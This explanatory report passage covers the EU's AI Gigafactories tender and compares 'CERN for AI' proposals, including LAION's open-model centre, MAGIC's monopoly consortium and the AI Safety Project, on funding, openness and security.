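| Further EU money, if the next budget allows | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Participating states must at least match what the EU pays. The EU and these states would together provide up to €10 billion, and EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) puts the expected private investment at €20 billion or more. The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase, so with matching national money, the public funding secured is about €2 billion of the €30 billion total. The rest of the EU's share depends on a post-2027 budget that the member states have yet to agree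 on.

€30 billion divided among seven sites is about €4.3 billion each, which fits EuroHPC JU's own estimate of at least €4–5 billion, but the amount differs between large and medium sites. The EU will pay at most 17% of what a site spends on computing hardware, so a consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on hardware to receive the full €1 billion for a large site, and about €2.9 billion to receive the full €500 million for a medium one. Schuhmann's higher estimates, equivalent to $5 billion to €8 billion for 100,000 GPUs, were therefore roughly right.

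### Who owns the machines, and what may leave them

The ownership of the gigafactories differs sharply from what LAION wanted. A consortium of companies and other partners finances, builds and runs each site under what EuroHPC JU calls a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". In 2025 the Commission had described a mix of grants and equity, and the equity could have made the public a part owner. In a note published before the call, EuroHPC JU still expected to let bidders choose between an upfront contribution to the hardware and a guaranteed purchase of computing time. The final tender offers only the purchase. Once the machines are running, the EU and the states will pay over five years for a guaranteed share of computing time.

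Researchers, public bodies and small companies can use that share. If a public authority needs a large part of a site at once, for example to train a foundation model, the operator only has to provide it "on a best-efforts basis". LAION had wanted large joint projects to have priority.

A Public Governance Body will oversee each site. Major changes to a site's ownership or strategic purpose will need its approval, as will access agreements with foreign organisations that raise security concerns. It will also monitor what types of users the site serves. These powers let public officials stop a hostile takeover, but not decide which models anyone should train.

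Users also do not have to publish their results. The minimum requirements for a gigafactory cover European control, energy and computing performance, but do not include a duty to release models. EuroHPC JU wants customers to be certain that their "proprietary AI models remain under their exclusive control", which is nearly the opposite of Schuhmann's condition that everyone who used the machine should publish the weights. EuroHPC JU does favour open-source components in the software that runs the sites, and a university could still choose to release a model it trained there, so whether the public gets any open models will depend on the users.

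Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) shows how far the plan had moved from the one the organisation endorsed in 2023. Bidders must show that they have customers, and large foreign cloud companies may serve as anchor customers, which commit early to a big share of the capacity. The services those companies sell from the sites may fall outside the rules on European control. Europe could end up subsidising data centres for the same firms that LAION wanted it to depend on less. As partial protection, the tender requires bidders to explain how they will broaden their customer base over time and to screen all users.

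Open Future also argues that building very large sites ahead of demand steers European AI towards methods that need them. Dietterich raised much the same worry about LAION's facility three years earlier.

### A slow start

Interest looked strong at first. The European Commission counted 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states after an informal call in 2025, and 18 member states signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to Agence Europe. Bids in the formal tender were originally due on 12 November 2026, but in October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of early bids is weak evidence about the final number, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days.

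The second delay is more relevant to LAION's plan, which asked five governments on three continents to pay for the whole facility. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) announced on 5 November that bidding for the medium sites would stay open until 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit money. The deadline for the large sites remained 3 December. Even within the EU, governments needed longer than planned to find their share, although companies were due to provide two thirds of the investment.

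Nokia, Telia and three other companies, bidding as a group, have proposed the kind of dispersed facility that Schölkopf preferred and Jitsev thought impractical. Their plan would link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). The rules allow this as long as one site reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents on its own.

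Selected consortia must begin operating within 18 months of signing their contracts. If they sign in mid-2027, the first phase could start in late 2028, more than five years after the petition.

### What public money has already built

Jitsev's own institution, Jülich, got a much larger computer sooner, when JUPITER opened there in September 2025. JUPITER is the centre with around 24,000 H100-equivalents that EuroHPC JU uses as its yardstick. It has nearly as many chips as the cluster thought to have trained GPT-4, and they are faster. A medium gigafactory in its first phase would be only slightly larger than JUPITER. In November 2026 JUPITER was among the world's ten most powerful systems, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC JU chose Jülich as the host in 2022, before LAION's 2023 petition, so the machine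 was not a response to it. Climate scientists, physicists and other researchers share JUPITER, so an AI group cannot expect to use the whole machine for months.

Public institutions have also released models that are open in LAION's sense. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published Apertus, a language model in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with its training code and the means to reconstruct its data. Its developers left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before they opted out. This partly addresses the objections of the artists on openPetition, although owners still have to opt out themselves. Apertus is strong among fully open models but well behind the best models from companies.

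OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, companies and computing centres, began work in February 2025 on open models for the EU's languages. Its budget of €37.4 million is less than 1% of the average cost of the gigafactories Europe plans to build, whose computers need not be used to make open models.

### A target that moved

In early 2023, 100,000 accelerators would have been about four times the size of the cluster that trained GPT-4. By 2026, the largest company clusters had several hundred thousand chips. In October 2025, Amazon opened one for the AI company Anthropic with nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. Each chip does roughly two thirds of the work of an H100, so the cluster was equivalent to more than 300,000 H100s, or three large gigafactories at full size. A centre built to LAION's specification would still be very useful for research, but it would no longer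 be at the forefront, where Schuhmann had intended that number of accelerators to put it.

Open models have meanwhile advanced without such a centre. The strongest open-weight models now come from companies, most of them Chinese, such as Z.AI with its GLM series. Hahn's article on the petition had reported Anthropic's warning that the richest companies' lead might become unassailable from 2025 or 2026. Other companies can still compete, as the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, but publicly funded teams are much further behind. A city administration can now run a capable model on its own servers, but the developer will probably be a Chinese company that has kept the training data private.

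## How does it differ from other proposals for a "CERN for AI"?

Others cited CERN as a model for AI research both before and after LAION did. Their proposals range from a safety laboratory to a guarded site with a legal monopoly on advanced AI. The proposals differ mostly on what the centre should publish and how it should treat the companies that already build AI models.

### What made CERN work

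Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, when many of their physicists were leaving for the United States and no single country among them could afford the largest machines. A treaty established the laboratory, and its member states pay for it. Each state sends two delegates to the governing council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists. Each state has one vote, and the council decides by simple majority, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute. The members share equipment, above all the Large Hadron Collider, which more than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building.

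Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who both signed LAION's April 2023 letter, lead the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. In a viewpoint from February 2026, Hoos and Irgens list six attributes that they think made CERN succeed:

1. A treaty gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. It takes only public money, and no company, single country or body such as the European Commission controls it.
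3. Every member appoints both a scientific and a political delegate.
4. Its funding is large and can last for decades, because the treaty binds the members.
5. It concentrates people, money and equipment in one place.
6. Researchers come for a time and then take what they have learned back to their home institutions.

LAION's petition only partly matches this list. Schuhmann and colleagues specified public funding, a single facility and oversight by elected institutions, but no treaty, budget commitment or voting rule. The board that Schuhmann later described to Smith would also have included business representatives, which is hard to reconcile with independence from industry. LAION wanted to concentrate chips in one place but have researchers use them remotely, so the centre would have had less of the daily contact that Hoos and Irgens value.

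The missing budget commitment is the most serious gap. A collider can run for decades, while AI chips fall behind within a few years. If a centre replaced $5 billion worth of chips every five years, it would need $1 billion a year for hardware alone. A government that had only agreed to "collaborate" could stop paying after an election. Chatham House notes that one advantage over physics facilities is that computing centres consist of many identical units, so members could start small and expand much faster than they could build a collider.

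Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words" when it compares its AI gigafactories to CERN. They describe the gigafactories as a series of supercomputers, and a second programme, AI for Science, as largely a set of calls for research grants. The tender supports their criticism, since private consortia will own the machines and no treaty secures the public funding.

Still, the six attributes come from one successful project. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, also has a treaty, public funding and a shared site, but it is many years behind schedule. The list is a better guide to whether a project resembles CERN than to whether it will work. People who use the label "CERN for AI" disagree even about the single site. EMBL's *A European strategy for AI in science* (2025) applies the label to the way European research organisations already cooperate, and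 proposes a federation of centres.

### Frontier models, public goods or safety

The name "CERN for AI" causes some confusion because it does not indicate what the centre would do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) distinguishes three purposes. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train the most capable models, safely and for shared benefit. A "CERN for AI for Good" would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research. A "CERN for AI Safety" would study how to understand and control AI systems. A centre could also simply provide computing time for any large research project.

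LAION combined frontier training with safety research. It also expected public benefits, but left it to the models' users to produce them. One good reason for the combination is that a centre that does only safety research has to ask companies for access to their models, and companies have commercial reasons to refuse. Training its own models lets a centre examine every stage of the process, but it must then keep building stronger models in order to study them.

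Sastry and colleagues also describe several ways of sharing a model. The centre could keep it and offer access through an API, or transfer the weights to licensed organisations in each member country, which would need very strong protection against theft. It could also publish the weights once the risk looked low enough, perhaps after other models had overtaken its own, whereas LAION took publication as its starting point.

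### What to do about the companies

In *The Need for New “AI Telescopes”*, Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist in California, calls for an "AI telescope", a multi-billion-dollar computing centre shared by thousands of academic laboratories. He points out that, unlike the Large Hadron Collider or the James Webb Space Telescope, it would put academics in direct competition with industry. Any AI centre has to decide how to deal with competition from firms that already own larger facilities.

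One kind of proposal would have the centre work on what companies neglect. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for shared basic research on the CERN model before LAION did. As Chatham House summarises the case, an international institution could take safety research beyond the capacity of any one firm or country, with a mission of scientific openness and respect for differing human values. It could supply tests, auditing tools and datasets that companies have little reason to pay for. It would need access to the strongest models, but not the world's largest computer.

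*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes such a centre, an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and ITER. It would have its own engineers and computing power, and would study leading developers' models by agreement with them. It would publish safety findings, but its members could own or license other inventions. Ho and colleagues warn that companies may not hand over models that visiting researchers could copy, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful. They suggest limiting what each visitor can see and giving researchers dual appointments.

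Ho and colleagues' other proposal, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would bring advanced AI to countries that the market serves badly. It would be a public-private partnership modelled on Gavi, which buys vaccines in bulk for poor countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank. It could buy access from companies or pay them to develop suitable systems. Like LAION, Ho and colleagues worry about people depending on a few firms' products, but they expect controls on the movement of model weights and might exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends. They also doubt that access alone would help much where people lack infrastructure and training, and free weights would not remove that obstacle either.

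CAIRNE wants Europe to depend less on American companies. Hoos and Irgens call on a coalition of EU member states and like-minded countries to build one pan-European research centre with public money. They share LAION's complaint about dependence but do not commit to its open-source remedy, since their viewpoint sets no rule on whether the centre should release its models.

In *Building CERN for AI*, a plan from early 2025, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations proposes an institution devoted to trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its first members would be the countries of the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, around four times the highest estimate for LAION's machine. Companies would join as partners and contribute some of the money. At least a quarter of the resources would go to foundational research,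 such as work on interpretability.

The think tank took much of the design from ARPA, the American defence research agency behind the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams. Work with possible military or criminal uses would usually go to an in-house team in a higher security tier, with very little outside collaboration. LAION had planned graded security for its safety laboratories, but the think tank would extend it to the whole institution, and openness would depend on the programme. The think tank prefers an EU joint undertaking, the legal form of EuroHPC JU, to a new treaty because it would be faster. Because of that choice and its private funding, the plan would fail two of the tests that Hoos and Irgens set.

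### The Italian manifesto

A newer campaign centers on Giorgio Parisi, an Italian physicist and Nobel laureate. Parisi and the mathematical physicist Pierluigi Contucci posted its founding manifesto on the petition site change.org in October 2025, the same month as a round table on the subject in Bologna. About 1,700 people have signed it online, fewer than half as many as signed LAION's petition, but the first signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known AI researchers.

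Contucci, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI*, propose almost the opposite of LAION's emphasis on scale. They want a small permanent staff and many visitors to look for models that need less data and computing. The centre would use existing European machines and gradually add its own. A separate technology hub would handle partnerships with industry and protect young firms from early takeovers. Contucci and colleagues expect varied sources of funding to protect the centre's independence, whereas Hoos and Irgens think only public money can.

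They would favour open-source release "when it does not endanger the public", so someone would have to decide what counts as danger. LAION's petition does not include that exception.

The manifesto's twelve principles do not mention CERN. The comparison became prominent in 2026, when Parisi and Contucci took part in a debate in Rome, listed in Accademia dei Lincei's *Un centro europeo per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). Italy's research minister, Anna Maria Bernini, fully supported the idea at the debate. The academy's account of the debate describes a public centre inspired by CERN and based on "open databases and code", but does not repeat the manifesto's exception for dangerous work. Seven months later, Umbria 24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) still described the idea as one proposal in a continuing debate.

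### A laboratory with a monopoly

The proposal that differs most from LAION's is MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Some developers define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose making the consortium the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from using more than a set amount of computation to train a model, and cloud companies would have to block such training runs. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, would stay legal.

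Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations for training a model under MAGIC. An A100 chip can perform up to 312 trillion a second. If LAION's centre trained a model on 100,000 of these chips at 40% of that speed, a reasonable rate for training, it would reach the limit in about 22 hours. Continuing past that point would be illegal under MAGIC's rules.

MAGIC's own computers would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would undergo background checks and could go to prison for disclosing secrets. They would first try to build provably safe systems as capable as existing models, and move to stronger ones only if they succeeded. Member states would share the benefits, which might begin with medical discoveries, but even their researchers would see results only after vetting.

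| Proposal | Purpose | Members | Openness | Security | Private laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | Frontier models and safety research | EU, US, UK, Canada, Australia, other willing countries | Models, code and data for everyone | Graded levels in the safety laboratories | Offer free alternatives to their models |
| Marcus | Shared basic research, especially on safety | International | Scientific openness | Not specified | Do research they neglect |
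| CAIRNE | European technological sovereignty | EU states and like-minded countries | Not specified | Not specified | Depend on them less, take no money from them |
| AI Safety Project | Safety research | A few concerned states and laboratories, later many | Publish safety findings | Limits on what each researcher sees | Study their models by agreement |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Access for countries the market neglects | Broad, with possible exclusions | Controlled access | Restrictions on moving weights | Buy from them or fund them |
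| MAGIC | Safe advanced AI | Any state that signs the treaty | Vetted results only | Isolated site, secrecy enforced by law | Ban their advanced training runs |
| Centre for Future Generations | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | European Economic Area, UK, Switzerland, Canada | Varies by programme | Two tiers | Partners and part funders |
| Contucci and colleagues | Basic research and efficient models | European, with partners elsewhere | Open source unless dangerous | Shared standards for evaluating risk | Partners, within limits |

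### One laboratory, two lessons

LAION's petition and MAGIC, a proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, make nearly the same complaint, that a handful of companies are making decisions for everyone. Both cite CERN and want governments to pool their resources in an international facility. LAION wants the facility to give its models to everyone, including rival developers, while Hausenloy and colleagues want it to have no rivals and to keep its models closed.

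Hausenloy and colleagues stress CERN's exclusive access to its collider, while LAION's proposal follows CERN's practice of sharing what it learns. The CERN announcement that Hausenloy and colleagues cite for exclusive access is about one of the collider's experiments releasing data to the public.

The comparison with CERN only partly supports either proposal. CERN is exclusive because colliders are expensive, and no treaty stops another country from building a larger one. The Montreal Protocol, which Hausenloy and colleagues also cite, is a better precedent for MAGIC's ban because under it states phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. CERN shares knowledge and data, whereas LAION wanted to release working systems.

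The proposals differ over which danger is worse. Publishing a strong model would defeat the purpose of a safe public laboratory if the model could do irreparable harm in the wrong hands or escape its makers' control. But if the greater danger is a few people controlling the technology, MAGIC could increase it by replacing several companies with one organisation. Sastry and colleagues warn that in the worst case an oppressive government could take over such a centre. If its models were open, other people could at least still use them.

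The plans also need different amounts of cooperation. LAION's centre could be useful even if only two or three countries paid for it, whereas MAGIC would fail if one capable country stayed out and kept training models. MAGIC's designers leave aside whether states would accept the ban, or how they would enforce it in law. Chatham House thinks it is probably harder to found an international body now than after the Second World War, because most leading laboratories are in the United States and China. This is a bigger obstacle for MAGIC, which needs both countries, than for LAION's plan, which named neither China nor Russia as a partner.

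A possible compromise is to publish each model only after others have overtaken it, as Sastry and colleagues suggest. LAION would still get open models, though no longer the strongest ones. This compromise would not satisfy Hausenloy and colleagues, because it depends on other developers continuing to advance.

### Is a model like a physics result?

Chatham House observes that CERN has concentrated on fundamental science rather than on technical standards or benchmarks. This focus affects what CERN can safely share. When its physicists announced the Higgs boson in 2012, people learned something about the universe, but they still needed a collider to produce the particle. By contrast, a foundation model requires an expensive machine to train, but anyone who downloads the weights can use it on much cheaper hardware.

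CERN's founders also chose research that they could safely publish. The CERN convention bars the laboratory from military research and requires it to make its results generally available. An AI centre cannot separate its work from military uses as clearly, because both defenders and attackers can use the same model.

The World Wide Web is the best counterexample from CERN's history. Tim Berners-Lee invented it there, and in 1993 CERN let anyone use the software free of charge. The software was a working tool with many uses, and CERN could not take it back, though few people would want it to have tried. The precedent supports LAION's belief that a public laboratory can do great good by giving a technology away. But it is little guide to the risks of open-source AI, because early web software could not write malicious code or explain how to grow a virus.

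Publishing findings while withholding some weights would come closer to CERN's practice, but even findings about safety can be sensitive. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that lets a small model match a larger one. If researchers developed it for safety and published it, other developers could use it to make their largest models much more capable.

Chatham House raises another limit, which has no counterpart in particle physics. Some risks appear only when people use a system, so no laboratory can find them all beforehand. LAION's plan would make these risks harder to detect in one way. A company that runs its model behind an API can watch for misuse, but a centre that lets people download the weights mostly cannot and would depend on users to report problems.
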